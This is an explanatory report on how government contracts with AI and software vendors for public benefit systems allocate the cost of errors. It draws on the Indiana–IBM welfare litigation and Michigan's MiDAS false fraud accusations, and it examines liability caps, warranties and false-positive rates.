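# Hidden liabilities when governments outsource public services to AI vendors

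## What governments buy and which contract terms decide who pays for errors

Governments hire private companies, called vendors, to build, supply or run software that decides, or helps officials decide, who gets unemployment pay, health cover, food assistance or a tax refund. Software that makes or shapes an official decision about a person is called an automated decision system, and it uses either fixed rules or a model learned from data.

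Every AI system that a government buys to deliver public services makes mistakes, as the clerks before it did, and each mistake costs somebody money. A family goes without a benefit for months, an agency pays for refunds and lawyers, or taxpayers buy a replacement system. The contract price includes little of this. Costs that appear later and fall on the public are hidden liabilities, and a few contract clauses largely determine their size. Officials usually agree to those clauses before anyone has tried the software on a real claim.

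Much of the evidence comes from US states, which run unemployment insurance and food assistance largely on federal money and often publish what they buy.

### Rules, scores and generated text

*Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023), an Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) survey of state contracts, sorts government systems by complexity into rule-based algorithms, machine-learning algorithms and generative AI.

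Rule-based software works like a flowchart. For example, if the applicant earned enough last year and the employer confirms a layoff, the program approves the claim. Anyone who has the code can trace a refusal to the line that caused it. It is harder to tell whether that line applies the law correctly, and if it doesn't, the error recurs in every case the line affects. Michigan's unemployment software, which falsely accused about 40,000 people of fraud, flagged applicants for leaving a field blank.

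A statistical model gives each person a score based on patterns in past cases. No line of code contains the rule, so an auditor learns little from reading the program. The auditor needs to test the model on cases with known right answers, and repeat the test as applicants and laws change. In 2020 Wisconsin worked with Google to train a model on four million old unemployment claims, then used it to score new claims that were stuck in a queue. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the head of the unemployment division said the system "made no mistakes". State auditors put its projected weekly error rate at 5.5% to 26.8%, and found that the department had relied on its initial testing instead of repeating it.

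Large language models, which generate text, are even harder to check. Their output has no fixed set of answers to score, and a fluent answer can be wrong. New York City's chatbot wrongly told landlords that they could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers. Nevada has agreed to a $1 million contract with Google for a tool that reads transcripts of unemployment appeals and recommends a decision, reportedly in five minutes instead of hours. The state says that a person reviews every decision, but nobody can reread a long hearing transcript in five minutes, and people under pressure tend to accept a machine's recommendation, which researchers call automation bias.

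### Counting wrong flags

A vendor's accuracy figure can be true and still mislead the buyer. Suppose a state receives 100,000 claims and 1% are fraudulent. Its fraud-detection system catches 95% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 4,950 | 5,900 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 94,050 | 94,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

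The system flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest claimants, a false-positive rate of 5%. Yet those wrong flags make up 84% of its 5,900 flags, because honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same software would produce 9,500 correct flags and 4,500 wrong ones, so only 32% of its flags would be wrong. A vendor that tests its product on a sample with a higher share of fraud than the agency's claims will therefore report a smaller share of wrong flags than the agency will get.

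Even specialists can confuse a false-positive rate with the share of fraud flags that are wrong. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), an article for the Federation of American Scientists, calls Michigan's 93% error figure a "false-positive rate". Ho and colleagues describe it as the error rate among the system's fraud findings, meaning that 93% of its flags were wrong. A false-positive rate of 93% would mean that the software accused 93 of every 100 honest claimants.

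This confusion matters in a contract because the system in the table, which gets 95,000 of 100,000 claims right, would meet a requirement of "95% accuracy". Software that flagged nobody would score 99%. A buyer who wants protection has to specify both error rates, the assumed fraud rate, and what happens to a person between the flag and the review. The 4,950 wrong flags waste staff time if a flag only sends the file to a clerk, but they leave 4,950 households without money if it stops the payment.

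Who loses also depends on the direction of the error. Wisconsin's tool could release a claim for payment or leave it for staff, and officials stressed that it denied nobody. Its mistakes would mostly have cost the state, through payments to the wrong people. It is also unclear whether staff did better than the tool. The federal measure of human decisions shows faults in 29% to 33% of cases, but that measure includes procedural lapses such as a poor explanation, and Ho and colleagues could not tell how the tool and staff compare.

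### Three ways to buy

In a tender, the agency publishes a request for proposals that sets out the work, the length of the contract, the rights over data and the legal responsibilities if something goes wrong. Companies submit bids, and officials score them, negotiate with the winner and sign the contract. Later amendments may renew or alter it. An amendment that pays the vendor for work outside the original scope is called a change order, and a vague request for proposals leads to more of them. Tenders favour large companies that can afford to write long bids, but Fergusson considers them the most transparent route.

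A sole-source award gives a contract to a company without competitive bidding. State laws allow this for emergencies, for some small or routine purchases, and when an agency has reason to deal with one particular company. During the pandemic, at least eight states bought an unemployment claims system from the consulting firm Deloitte this way, for more than $410 million in total. They did so to move quickly, which left officials little time to test what they were buying.

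The third way is to join another government's contract. The National Association of State Procurement Officials (NASPO) runs the main American scheme through its contracting arm, NASPO ValuePoint. A lead state invites bids and negotiates a master agreement with each successful vendor. Any other state can then sign a short document, called a participating addendum, and order from the vendor's catalogue without running its own bidding process.

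Fergusson is half right to describe such purchases as happening without competitive bids. Companies do compete, but for a place on a list that ranges from cloud storage to consulting. Utah led the latest round, for which NASPO ValuePoint's *Portfolio Map* records 290 responses. The evaluators scored 271 of them and accepted 58. The winners' agreements run from September 16, 2026 to September 15, 2036 and set minimum discounts off their catalogue prices. No round measured how often a given fraud detector flags honest people in a given state.

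A joining state can still change the terms. NASPO ValuePoint says the master agreement's conditions govern every order except where the addendum alters them, and it gives indemnification as an example of a term a state may alter. In May 2026, Iowa joined Deloitte's agreement under the previous round, ticked the form's box for changes, and attached its own general terms. A state that ticks the box for no changes accepts whatever the lead state negotiated, including any gaps.

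### The clauses that move the cost

The specification is the written statement of what the system must do, and most of the buyer's remedies depend on it. NASPO ValuePoint's *Participating Addendum* for Iowa defines a deficiency as a fault that keeps the product from materially meeting a specification. If the specifications set no limit on the rate of wrongful refusals, the state will struggle to show that a high rate is a deficiency, and it may have to pay for the repair through a change order. Iowa has somewhat more protection because it counts the vendor's own proposal among the specifications.

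A warranty is a vendor's promise that a product will perform as described for a set time, and that the vendor will fix it for free if it doesn't. The Arizona Auditor General's *Review of Selected State Practices for Information Technology Procurement* (2013) lists 90-day, one-year and lifetime warranties among the state's standard options. A benefit system may run for ten years, and a flaw that only appears when the law changes in year four can easily fall outside the warranty. One vendor told the auditors that it could hardly promise a system would suit a purpose that kept changing. That is a fair point, but it leaves the state with the risk that the system will stop meeting its needs.

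A liability cap limits how much the vendor must pay the government for its failures. An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other. Lawyers call claims between the state and its vendor first-party claims, and claims from people outside the contract, such as benefit applicants, third-party claims. A master agreement in the files of the City of Santa Ana obliges the contractor to cover third-party claims "to the extent arising from" its own wilful or negligent acts, or its breach of contract. Under this wording, the parties can dispute how much of a claim each must cover. If the agency described a rule wrongly and the vendor coded it as described, each can blame the other.

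Ownership clauses determine who may keep the code and the data. Illinois secured sole ownership of everything that Thomson Reuters, a data and software company, made under one contract. Other agencies rent a service and never see the program. Under Iowa's addendum, Deloitte releases the source code only if the state asks for it and Deloitte agrees in the particular order, so the vendor can refuse at the time of purchase. Under Michigan's later contract, Deloitte deposits the code and its documentation in escrow with an outside agent, who can verify them at the state's request and expense.

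An audit right lets the government or its auditor inspect and test the system, its data and its logs. Its usefulness depends on what it covers. Michigan's contract for the software behind the false fraud accusations let the state inspect the vendor's privacy and security programme on site, but that clause did not cover the accuracy of the fraud findings.

An exit right lets the government leave and take its data, documentation and working system with it. Without one, the agency gradually becomes locked in, meaning that switching suppliers costs so much that it stays even when dissatisfied. According to Kim and Kesari, lock-in also happens because staff learn the vendor's system instead of the process underneath it.

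### A cap at work

A hypothetical agency buys a claims system for $2.5 million under a contract that caps the vendor's liability at twice the price, or $5 million. A programming error costs 40,000 people $1,000 each, beyond any benefits the state already owed them. A system with the 5% false-positive rate in the table would wrongly flag 40,000 people in roughly 800,000 claims.

Suppose an error causes a $40 million loss and the vendor pays at most $5 million. Taxpayers and the victims bear at least $35 million between them, and the split depends on how much the agency repays the victims. If it repays them in full and recovers $5 million from the vendor, taxpayers lose $35 million. If it repays half, it spends $20 million and recovers $5 million, so taxpayers lose $15 million and the victims lose $20 million. If it repays nothing, the victims bear the full $40 million, and the vendor may pay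 nothing because the agency has little loss of its own to claim.

Arizona officials told the Auditor General that limiting a vendor's damages in effect creates a state obligation, and state law forbids obligations for which the legislature has voted no money. A separate statute still lets the state agree to caps if its risk manager approves. An agency that accepts a cap becomes responsible for first-party losses above that limit.

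Liability caps are usually based on the contract price, which isn't tied to how much harm the software can do. Thomson Reuters agreed to charge no more than $45,000 for the first phase of a fraud-detection contract in Iowa. A cap of twice that amount would pay 90 people $1,000 each.

States differ in which losses a vendor's liability cap covers. In 2013 the Arizona auditors found that, of nine other states, six limited the vendor's liability for first-party damages and none limited it for third-party damages. Virginia has since gone further. The Code of Virginia's *Major information technology project procurement; terms and conditions* caps a supplier's indemnities and liability together at twice the value of the contract. The cap does not apply to fraud, recklessness or wilful misconduct, or to negligence that causes bodily injury or damages physical property. An ordinary programming error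 that wrongly cuts off thousands of people's benefits would seem to stay under the cap, because losing a benefit is neither bodily injury nor damage to physical property.

Virginia officials can seek a higher liability limit if they decide before inviting bids that a project is exceptionally risky. The state technology agency's buying manual, VITA's *Liability limitations in IT contracts*, gives public safety systems as its example of high risk. It also advises agencies, with some exceptions, against holding suppliers responsible for third-party claims arising from indirect damages. Tennessee's statute, which appears as PocketLaw's *Procurement of Goods and Services With Limitation of a Contractor's Liability*, sets the minimum cap at twice the contract value. A contract may set a lower cap only if the chief procurement officer finds that the state would otherwise pay more or fail to get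 the goods.

### Three routes to compensation

The government can claim against the vendor under the contract, but the liability cap limits how much it can recover, and the specification and warranty limit the grounds for a claim. Arizona's standard indemnity also excludes claims caused by the state's own negligence, and an agency that switched on untested software may have been negligent. Suing is hard in practice for an agency locked in to its vendor, because it depends on that company to pay out benefits every week.

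Citizens can sue the government, and in the United States they usually do so on the ground of due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing before the state takes away a benefit or property. Ho and colleagues trace how the federal suit over Michigan's software shrank to four plaintiffs after the court declined to treat the claimants as a class because their losses differed. The agency's supervisors then won qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal damages unless they broke clearly established law. By contrast, Fergusson (2023), in *Public Benefits, Private Vendors*, reports a federal appeals ruling that Arkansas officials could be personally liable for harm from an automated Medicaid system.

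People who win a lawsuit do not always receive money. Missouri's understaffed food assistance office denied people benefits for missing interviews that they had no practical way to schedule. A federal court ordered the state to improve and submit to monitoring, but the order did not include damages.

The citizen can also sue the vendor, but this is usually the weakest position of the three. The citizen has no contract with the company, so cannot enforce its promises unless the agency wrote in rights for third parties, which Fergusson urges agencies to consider. Ordinary negligence and product law developed around injuries and damaged goods, and the court in the Michigan case dismissed the product and gross-negligence claims because the harm was not the kind those claims require. Evidence is also hard to get. When EPIC asked Illinois for the source code and error rates of its unemployment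 fraud software, the state refused because they were "proprietary and confidential".

### What the contracts contain

Kim and Kesari sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in Utah, California and Florida, and classed 77% as standard boilerplate. Provisions on transparency, such as audit rights and reporting duties, made up 5.3%, those on cybersecurity 3.0%, and those on fairness and accountability, such as bias testing, 2.4%. That is an average of about 0.9 transparency provisions and 0.4 fairness and accountability provisions per contract.

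The count of provisions is a good sign of what negotiators spend their time on, but it is a poor guide to who pays for errors. Kim and Kesari classify indemnification as boilerplate, although it is one of the clauses that decide who pays. A provision's share of the contract also doesn't measure its strength. One well-drafted right to test the software on live cases protects a government better than ten reporting duties, and the share of either shrinks as the contract gets longer. The sample covers only three states, and Utah's contracts may well resemble the others more than chance would explain, because Utah is the lead state for many shared agreements.

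EPIC's collection is broader and rougher. Fergusson found 621 contracts across all 50 states and put the ten largest vendors, led by Deloitte, at more than $715 million of an estimated $720 million total. Kim and Kesari, using the same data, report that the average contract runs seven years, the median value is about $1 million, and more than four in five contracts came through NASPO ValuePoint.

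These dollar figures have several limitations. EPIC sent records requests to agencies already known to use AI, and about twenty of them returned nothing useful. Its definition of an AI system includes simple rule-based software. Where a shared agreement gave no total, Fergusson estimated the most it could cost if every participating state bought everything on offer, and listed that amount for each state. For example, the same $2,372,080 for an Aisera chatbot is listed for both Alabama and Alaska, whether or not either state ordered one. The $1 million median is also hard to reconcile with EPIC's printed table, where only one of Alabama's ten entries is above $120,000. However, EPIC updates the data online, and Kim and Kesari may have used a later version. Vendor concentration is probably real, but the 99% share that the totals imply is largely a product of the method.

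### Why governments accept these terms

Many agencies outsource because they cannot do the work alone. During the pandemic, unemployment claims rose to as much as 33 times their normal level. One state estimated that it needed at least three times its staff but managed to add only 42%. Wisconsin hired more than 1,300 people and still had 770,000 claims waiting, which the department says its scoring tool cleared in a month. Missouri's experience shows that an agency can wrong people just as badly by leaving an overwhelmed office unchanged.

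Sharing a contract also makes financial sense because the fifty states need broadly similar software for similar programmes. A joint contract spares each state the expense of its own tender and may win a better price. Oregon has run its own system for long-term care since 1995, so in-house work is possible, but a state needs to be able to hire and keep programmers.

There is also a case for capping vendors' liability. Vendors told the Arizona auditors that unlimited liability exposes them to risk out of proportion to the contract, and representatives of publicly traded companies said their shareholders would not accept it. One vendor refused to bid on such terms, and others said they might raise their prices. State technology chiefs came to agree. In *Call To Action* (2016), the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) urged every state to drop unlimited liability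 and counted 36 that had done so, up from 28 of 49 in an earlier survey reported by Government Technology. NASCIO says competition improved as a result.

The evidence for that last claim is thin. NASCIO gives no bid counts or prices. The Arizona auditors relied on interviews with six vendors and three trade groups and on twenty survey replies, all from people with an interest in the answer. Their own sample of 14 tenders suggests the opposite. Vendors asked to limit liability in six, and the state changed any of its risk terms in only three, so Arizona seems to have usually found sellers on its standard terms.

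The economic argument for liability caps is stronger than the data. If the $2.5 million system has a 1% chance of the $40 million failure, a vendor without a cap faces an expected loss of $400,000. It has to add at least 16% to its price, and probably more, since the failure could bankrupt it. A state can absorb a rare large loss more easily than a company can. With the $5 million cap, the vendor's expected loss falls to $50,000, and the state gets a lower bid and a wider choice of bidders.

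But the other $350,000 of expected loss has moved to the public and appears in no budget line. A vendor that looks only at its own costs would have spent up to $400,000 on testing that removed the danger, but will now spend no more than $50,000. The strongest reason to leave a good part of the risk with the vendor is that it writes the code and is often the only party able to test it.

The Iowa Legislature's *Authorization of limitation of vendor liability and criteria* (2025) lets officials accept a cap on a vendor's liability if refusing one would mean a higher price, a worse product or no supplier, and if the cap is also reasonable given the risks of the purchase and its intended use. These conditions are sensible on paper. Bidders will gladly supply evidence for the first, but judging the second requires an estimate of how often the system will be wrong and what each error will cost,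 and an agency that has never asked for error rates lacks the data to make one.

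## Indiana and IBM: a whole welfare office handed to one contractor

In December 2006 Indiana hired IBM to modernise and run much of its welfare office under a ten-year contract worth about $1.3 billion. IBM accepted penalties for processing applications too inaccurately, but these would start only once the new system covered all 92 counties. It had reached 59 when the state cancelled the contract in October 2009, so the penalties never applied. The two sides then spent more than nine years in court over what they owed each other.

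### What IBM took over

Governor Mitch Daniels inherited a welfare system with high error rates, fraud and poor service, and called it the worst in America. Analysts found that applicants were making more than two million unnecessary trips a year to welfare offices. *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (Indiana Court of Appeals, 2014) describes how officials copied a model from Texas, in which people applied online or by phone and a central operation replaced the county offices. IBM bid jointly with twelve other companies. The rival bidders dropped out, leaving the state with nobody else to negotiate with.

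IBM was the main contractor, and ACS Human Services, a Dallas company, did the largest share of the work. About 1,500 state employees moved to IBM's subcontractors. The state kept control of policy and made the final decision on each application, but the contractors ran the phone lines and handled the paperwork used to make that decision.

Previously, a caseworker in a local office handled a household's whole case. The new system split each case into tasks, which software sent to different workers. A document centre scanned the paperwork applicants sent in. This automated decision system followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. The court records describe workflow software, checklists and standard reason codes.

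### What went wrong

In June 2007 Mitch Roob, head of Indiana's Family and Social Services Administration, complained to an IBM vice president of "tens of thousands of calls unanswered". The state still approved a pilot in 12 counties that October, then added 27 counties in March 2008 and another 20 in May.

Bad luck and the state's own actions both contributed to the problems that followed. The recession more than doubled the state's unemployment rate, and floods in 2008 forced the state to move about a third of the project's workforce onto emergency claims. State officials expanded IBM's work eleven times, which added $178 million to the price, and a new health insurance plan drew far more applications than they had predicted. Officials were also slow to complain. In October 2008 a senior official rated IBM mostly nine or ten out of ten in a satisfaction survey, and in December Daniels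 called the new system "far better than what preceded it".

*Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), an Indiana Supreme Court decision, describes the process applicants went through. A computer scheduled an interview, after which the applicant received a form with boxes ticked for each kind of proof required, such as identity, income or bank accounts. If anything was missing at the deadline, the agency refused the application or stopped the benefit. According to the ACLU (2012), the civil liberties group that brought the case, the agency could ask for 20 to 30 documents and would reject an application if one was missing. A family that had sent every document could therefore lose its benefits because the office scanned one under the wrong heading.

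In March 2009 Anne Murphy, Roob's successor, sent IBM a list of 36 problems, including misfiled scans, letters that never reached applicants, long waits, high staff turnover and late decisions. IBM replied that 21 of the 36 were unrelated to any performance measure in the contract, and that six more concerned measures not yet in force. IBM still agreed to a repair plan in July. Later that month the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, told Indiana that it was consistently breaking federal rules on processing applications and that people were wrongly losing cover.

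By September the state had chosen what it called Plan B, a "hybrid" system. It kept much of the technology but moved decisions back to local offices and offered more face-to-face help. The state asked IBM to build this system but could not afford IBM's price. On October 15, 2009, Murphy gave notice that the state was ending the contract because of IBM's failures. The state had paid IBM about $437 million.

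### How IBM could pass most of its tests

The contract attached liquidated damages, which are sums fixed in advance for particular failures, to several sets of measures. Missing a major rollout milestone cost IBM $150,000 to $350,000, while missing a routine indicator, such as how quickly staff processed applications, cost $500 to $5,000. The state was paying about $12 million a month at the time, so the largest routine penalty was about 0.04% of a month's fees. The accuracy measures had not started.

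Judge David Dreyer heard the case without a jury in 2012, in a six-week trial with 92 witnesses. He found that IBM had consistently met 19 of the 24 indicators, including system availability, document scanning, document indexing and performance reporting. But the timeliness indicators "were consistently missing the mark", and the state estimated that at least 80,000 of a million applications had been late in the twelve months it measured.

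Dreyer nevertheless ruled that IBM had substantially performed the contract. Because each indicator carried the same penalty, he reasoned that the parties must have thought them equally important, so late decisions counted no more than server uptime. IBM had paid the penalties, which he treated as an alternative way of meeting its obligations. He also weighed the failures against the state's gains, including savings of about $40 million a year, reduced fraud, electronic files and the foundations of the hybrid system.

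This reading was harsh on applicants, but it followed from the numbers the state had agreed to. A welfare office scored on 24 equally weighted items, several of them about whether its systems are running, can get a good mark while tens of thousands of families wait. The 2014 appeal ruling names six of the 19 indicators that IBM met, and none of those six measured whether a refusal was correct.

Dreyer wrote that "neither party deserves to win this case" (Law360, 2012). He awarded IBM about $12 million on top of the $40 million he had already granted it, and gave the state nothing.

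### Why the Supreme Court found a breach

The state could end the contract "for cause" only if IBM's breach was material, meaning serious enough to justify ending it. Otherwise, the state had ended it by choice, and IBM could claim termination payments and owed no damages. The Court of Appeals reversed Dreyer's ruling in 2014, with one judge dissenting. It held that the most important part of the contract was its stated policy objectives, above all timely and accurate decisions for people who qualified, and that IBM had failed to meet them.

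Two years later the Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016) reached the same result by different reasoning. IBM had correctly argued that, under the contract, the policy objectives could not add to its duties. The justices agreed that the appeals court may have relied too heavily on those objectives. They instead applied the contract's own test of whether a breach was "material considering this Agreement as a whole". The same clause let the state end the contract over a series of smaller breaches that were serious only when taken together.

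The contract listed eight ways to judge IBM's work, and one was whether the state found it satisfactory, so the state's dissatisfaction could count as evidence. Legally, that dissatisfaction had to be reasonable, and IBM's own executives had testified that it was. One said the project had not performed at a level he would have found satisfactory.

The justices then rejected Dreyer's other reasons. Paying the penalties did not excuse IBM's failures, because the clause that created the penalties expressly preserved the state's right to terminate. IBM could not blame the recession or the floods, because it had not requested a change order for the recession or given notice of the floods, as the contract required. It could not blame the new health plan, because the state had paid it extra for that work. The state's motives for ending the deal were irrelevant. The benefits the state had received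 were also irrelevant, because IBM had been well paid for them.

The state won because of a few sentences in the contract and some candid witnesses. Its performance indicators, which filled a whole schedule of the contract, helped IBM at least as much as they helped the state. An agency with the same indicators might well have lost without the clause on accumulated breaches or the clause that preserved its termination rights.

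### The sum

The Supreme Court sent the case back to determine how much money was owed. Dreyer ruled in May 2016 that the state had not proved any damages. The state asked for a different judge, and the Supreme Court ordered the change and vacated his ruling. In August 2017 Judge Heather Welch awarded the state $128 million, minus what the state owed IBM.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Direct damages, mainly the cost of replacing IBM's services | $125,000,000 |
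| Consequential damages, for knock-on losses | $3,000,000 |
| Less fees for taking over IBM's subcontracts | −$40,000,000 |
| Less equipment the state kept | −$9,510,795 |
| Less fees for two change orders | −$311,096 |
| Net payment from IBM to Indiana | $78,178,109 |

The change-order line is what remains after subtracting the court's other figures. IBM appealed, and Louisville Public Media's *IBM To Appeal Order To Pay Indiana $78 Million* (2017) quoted the company as saying it had worked "diligently" on the system. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld the award in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019).

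Courts ruled three times on when interest began on IBM's $49.5 million. IBM wanted it to run from 2012, and the appeals court agreed. At the statutory 6%, each year of interest came to about $3 million. The justices moved the starting point to the later judgment, and on rehearing that October they set it at March 14, 2018 (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2019).

### Why the injured party paid to leave

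Normally a party that commits a material breach cannot collect under the contract it broke. Indiana still owed IBM almost $50 million because the state had agreed to pay for certain things if it ended the contract, and then used them.

Subcontractors did most of the work, and IBM did not usually let customers take over its subcontracts. Indiana negotiated that right for a fee. If the state took over subcontracts in the first seven years, it would pay $10 million for the one with ACS and $5 million for each of the other major ones. After the termination, it took over the ACS subcontract and six others, which comes to $40 million. It turned down an eighth subcontract because, it said, "the value wasn't there".

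The contract waived these fees after a termination for cause, but only if the state ended all the services in a subcontract. Indiana wanted the phones answered the next morning, so it kept the subcontractors working.

The state argued that the fees were an unenforceable penalty for leaving. The appeals judges disagreed because the fees depended on taking over a subcontract, not on ending the main contract, so the state could have left without paying them. IBM had to provide handover services for up to a year, during which Indiana could have found other suppliers. The judges added that the state would be unjustly enriched if it kept, without paying, something it had itself valued at $40 million. They said the benefits included a ready-made set of contracts, trained staff and prices fixed for ten years.

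The argument about prices is weaker than it looks because Indiana kept the subcontracts on their original terms for only about a month while it negotiated new ones, which cost far more. Indiana paid $40 million for little more than uninterrupted service.

Indiana kept 339 servers, 4,289 workstations, 6,859 monitors, and other hardware and licences. It had budgeted $9.5 million to buy them but never paid IBM's invoice. It did pay IBM $4.4 million to support the software during the handover. This brought the cost of leaving to about $54 million before the state had spent anything on the replacement.

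The finding of breach relieved the state of $2.6 million in other closing payments and defeated IBM's claim for $43.4 million in deferred fees. A right to exit at no cost if the vendor failed would have been worth far more, though IBM would presumably have charged for it in 2006.

### Had the state bought the same thing twice?

Nearly all of the $128 million depended on whether the hybrid system replaced what IBM had failed to deliver or was a different and better product. Under the contract, direct damages included "reprocurement costs", the reasonable extra cost of obtaining services "similar to" the terminated ones. The contract capped liability at $125 million for direct damages and $3 million for consequential damages.

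IBM argued that the hybrid was a different product. IBM's system had relied on a central call centre and split cases into tasks, while the hybrid returned decisions to local offices and cases to caseworkers, and the state had rewritten the subcontractors' duties to match. The Indiana Court of Appeals rejected this argument in *Int'l Bus. Machs. Corp. v. State* in 2018. IBM's original proposal had promised face-to-face help, a schedule to the contract called for a help centre in every county, and no clause required a central call centre. The state's lawyer said the only difference was that the hybrid worked, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Long-running IBM suit against state back before COA*.

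The award included more than $103 million for the higher cost of the subcontractors and $22.5 million for items such as hardware and software maintenance, overtime, new leases and consultants.

Justice Geoffrey Slaughter dissented on this point when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 2019. He accepted that IBM had broken the contract, but thought it should pay only for the difference between what it had promised and what it had delivered. His best evidence was that the state had first asked IBM to build the hybrid through a change order. "Parties do not negotiate proposed changes to an agreement that already requires those things," he wrote. In his view, the hybrid's additional costs were at most consequential damages, so the $3 million cap applied. If the cap had removed the whole $125 million, Indiana would have owed IBM about $47 million.

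Slaughter's point about the change order is hard to rebut, and the state's own conduct also supports it. When Daniels cancelled the contract, he blamed "a flawed concept" rather than a lack of effort by IBM. The appeals court was also somewhat inconsistent. It treated the hybrid as essentially the system Indiana had ordered, yet it refused to make IBM pay for 50 new managers because those jobs had not existed under the old system.

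On the other side, the clause required only similar services, and Indiana had been careful to buy a result rather than particular components. Its first call for ideas in 2005 named possible components but made none compulsory. If the contract had required a central call centre, IBM would have had a much stronger argument that a system without one was a new purchase. The majority's reading seems better for a contract written this way, though it was a close call with a large sum at stake.

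Slaughter also warned that vendors would now refuse to work for the state or raise their prices to cover unknown obligations. He gave no estimate and said the size of the effect might be unknowable. The warning is probably overstated, since IBM paid no more than the cap it had agreed to in 2006, but the ruling did change how easily a state could reach that cap.

### What the refused applicants received

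The applicants had no part in this. Their case was *Perdue v. Gargano*, a class action that the ACLU of Indiana filed against the state agency in 2008 over the letters sent with each refusal.

A refusal letter gave a code and a stock phrase, such as "Failure to cooperate in verifying income", but did not identify the missing document. Someone who had sent everything could not tell whether the office had lost a payslip, misread a bank statement or wanted something else, and so could not prepare an appeal. The state argued that the letter should be read together with the earlier form listing the required documents. In March 2012 the Indiana Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the letters violated due process, because a person is entitled to know the individual facts behind a decision.

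The rest of the ruling was less favourable to claimants. A lower court had barred the agency from denying food stamps for a "failure to cooperate", reasoning that federal law allowed denial only when someone refused to cooperate. The justices lifted that ban, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012). Sheila Perdue, the named plaintiff, who has a disability and had lost her benefits, won the right to reasonable help with applying, but not necessarily to a caseworker.

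None of the plaintiffs received money under the ruling. They had asked the court only to declare their rights and order the agency to change, and the ACLU described the outcome as changes to the intake process. Those changes came slowly. The state had already modified the system, but the Indianapolis Business Journal reported that the ACLU's lawyer thought the problem persisted. A separate federal class action over late food stamps led to an agreed court order in 2009 for faster processing of future applications, according to NCLEJ, a legal advocacy group that brought the case.

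In the year of the Perdue ruling, Indiana argued in one court that IBM had failed applicants and in another that the letters denying them benefits were good enough.

### What the judgment left out

The courts refused to award Indiana $36.5 million for the salaries of 48 eligibility staff and 50 managers. The state had hired the eligibility staff before it ended the contract and could not show that IBM's breach had caused the expense. The judges saw the hiring of the managers as restoring staffing that Indiana had chosen to give up in 2006.

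The cap on damages reduced the award further. It limited damages to the greater of $125 million and the fees for the twelve months before the state's most recent "claim". Indiana had paid IBM at least $158 million in the year before it gave notice in October 2009, but it did not demand damages until it sued in May 2010, when the twelve-month total had fallen below $125 million. The delay mattered only if the salaries were also counted, because the other direct losses that the court itemised came to little more than $125 million. If the state had won both points, it could have collected up to $33 million more.

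The contract also left a gap in coverage for federal penalties. The Indiana Court of Appeals noted in 2014 that the federal government had penalised the state for IBM's failings. IBM cited a clause requiring it to reimburse half of any penalty for missing certain federal targets, but only after the system had reached every county. Under that clause, IBM owed nothing for the years when the system was failing.

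The itemised award contains nothing for the people who went without food assistance or medical care. The ACLU, which sued, estimated that hundreds of thousands of people were wrongly denied Medicaid. The rulings in the IBM case give no count of wrongful refusals. They do count late applications, because the contract had an indicator for lateness, and IBM's penalty for missing it was at most $5,000.

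## Michigan's unemployment fraud software: who paid for the false accusations

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software that falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The state refunded about $20.8 million and paid another $20 million to settle a class action. The companies that worked on the system paid $180,000 to four people.

The software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. Judge David Lawson, who heard the case against the vendors in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in his December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*.

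### From a flag to a seized tax refund

Michigan ordered MiDAS after a deep recession in which unemployment peaked at 15.3%. In 2010, the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that state auditors had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

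A fraud case could begin when a former employer objected to a claim, for example by saying that the worker had quit, or when MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages employers reported each quarter. The agency asked employers to break those wages down by week. If an employer didn't, MiDAS divided the total by 13 and assigned an equal share to every week. Judge Alice Batchelder's partial dissent in the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) gave the example of someone who drew benefits in January and earned $1,300 at a new job in March. That person would appear to have earned $100 a week while unemployed.

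The agency's records on Khadija Cole, who later sued, show wages of $733.45 in each of 13 weeks. The agency charged her $4,706 for overpaid benefits in those weeks, plus a penalty of $18,824.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a form with two questions. The *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in December 2020, reproduces them. The first asked whether the person had intentionally given false information. The second asked why they believed they were entitled to benefits, and offered eight answers. MiDAS treated three of them as fraud, including "I needed the money", even if the person had answered no to the first question. Four others, such as not understanding how to report earnings, led to a demand for repayment without a fraud finding. Only "Other" took a case out of automatic processing. There was no option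 for people who believed they had met the rules.

Under the agency's rules, which it called logic trees, MiDAS also recorded intentional fraud against anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. Under Michigan law, fraud required an intentional falsehood, but the software could not assess intent. The US Department of Labor later found that most of the intentional-fraud cases it reviewed were based on a missing reply.

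Many people never saw the form. MiDAS searched claims going back six years, so it often sent the form to people who had long since found work or moved. Online users got a generic email telling them to check their account, and the form did not contain the word "fraud". When the post office returned letters as undeliverable, the agency did not look for a newer address, and MiDAS kept using the old one.

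MiDAS usually made its automatic findings at night. The log for Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, shows MiDAS issuing decisions and closing her cases within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Staff could also make findings themselves, but they applied the same logic trees.

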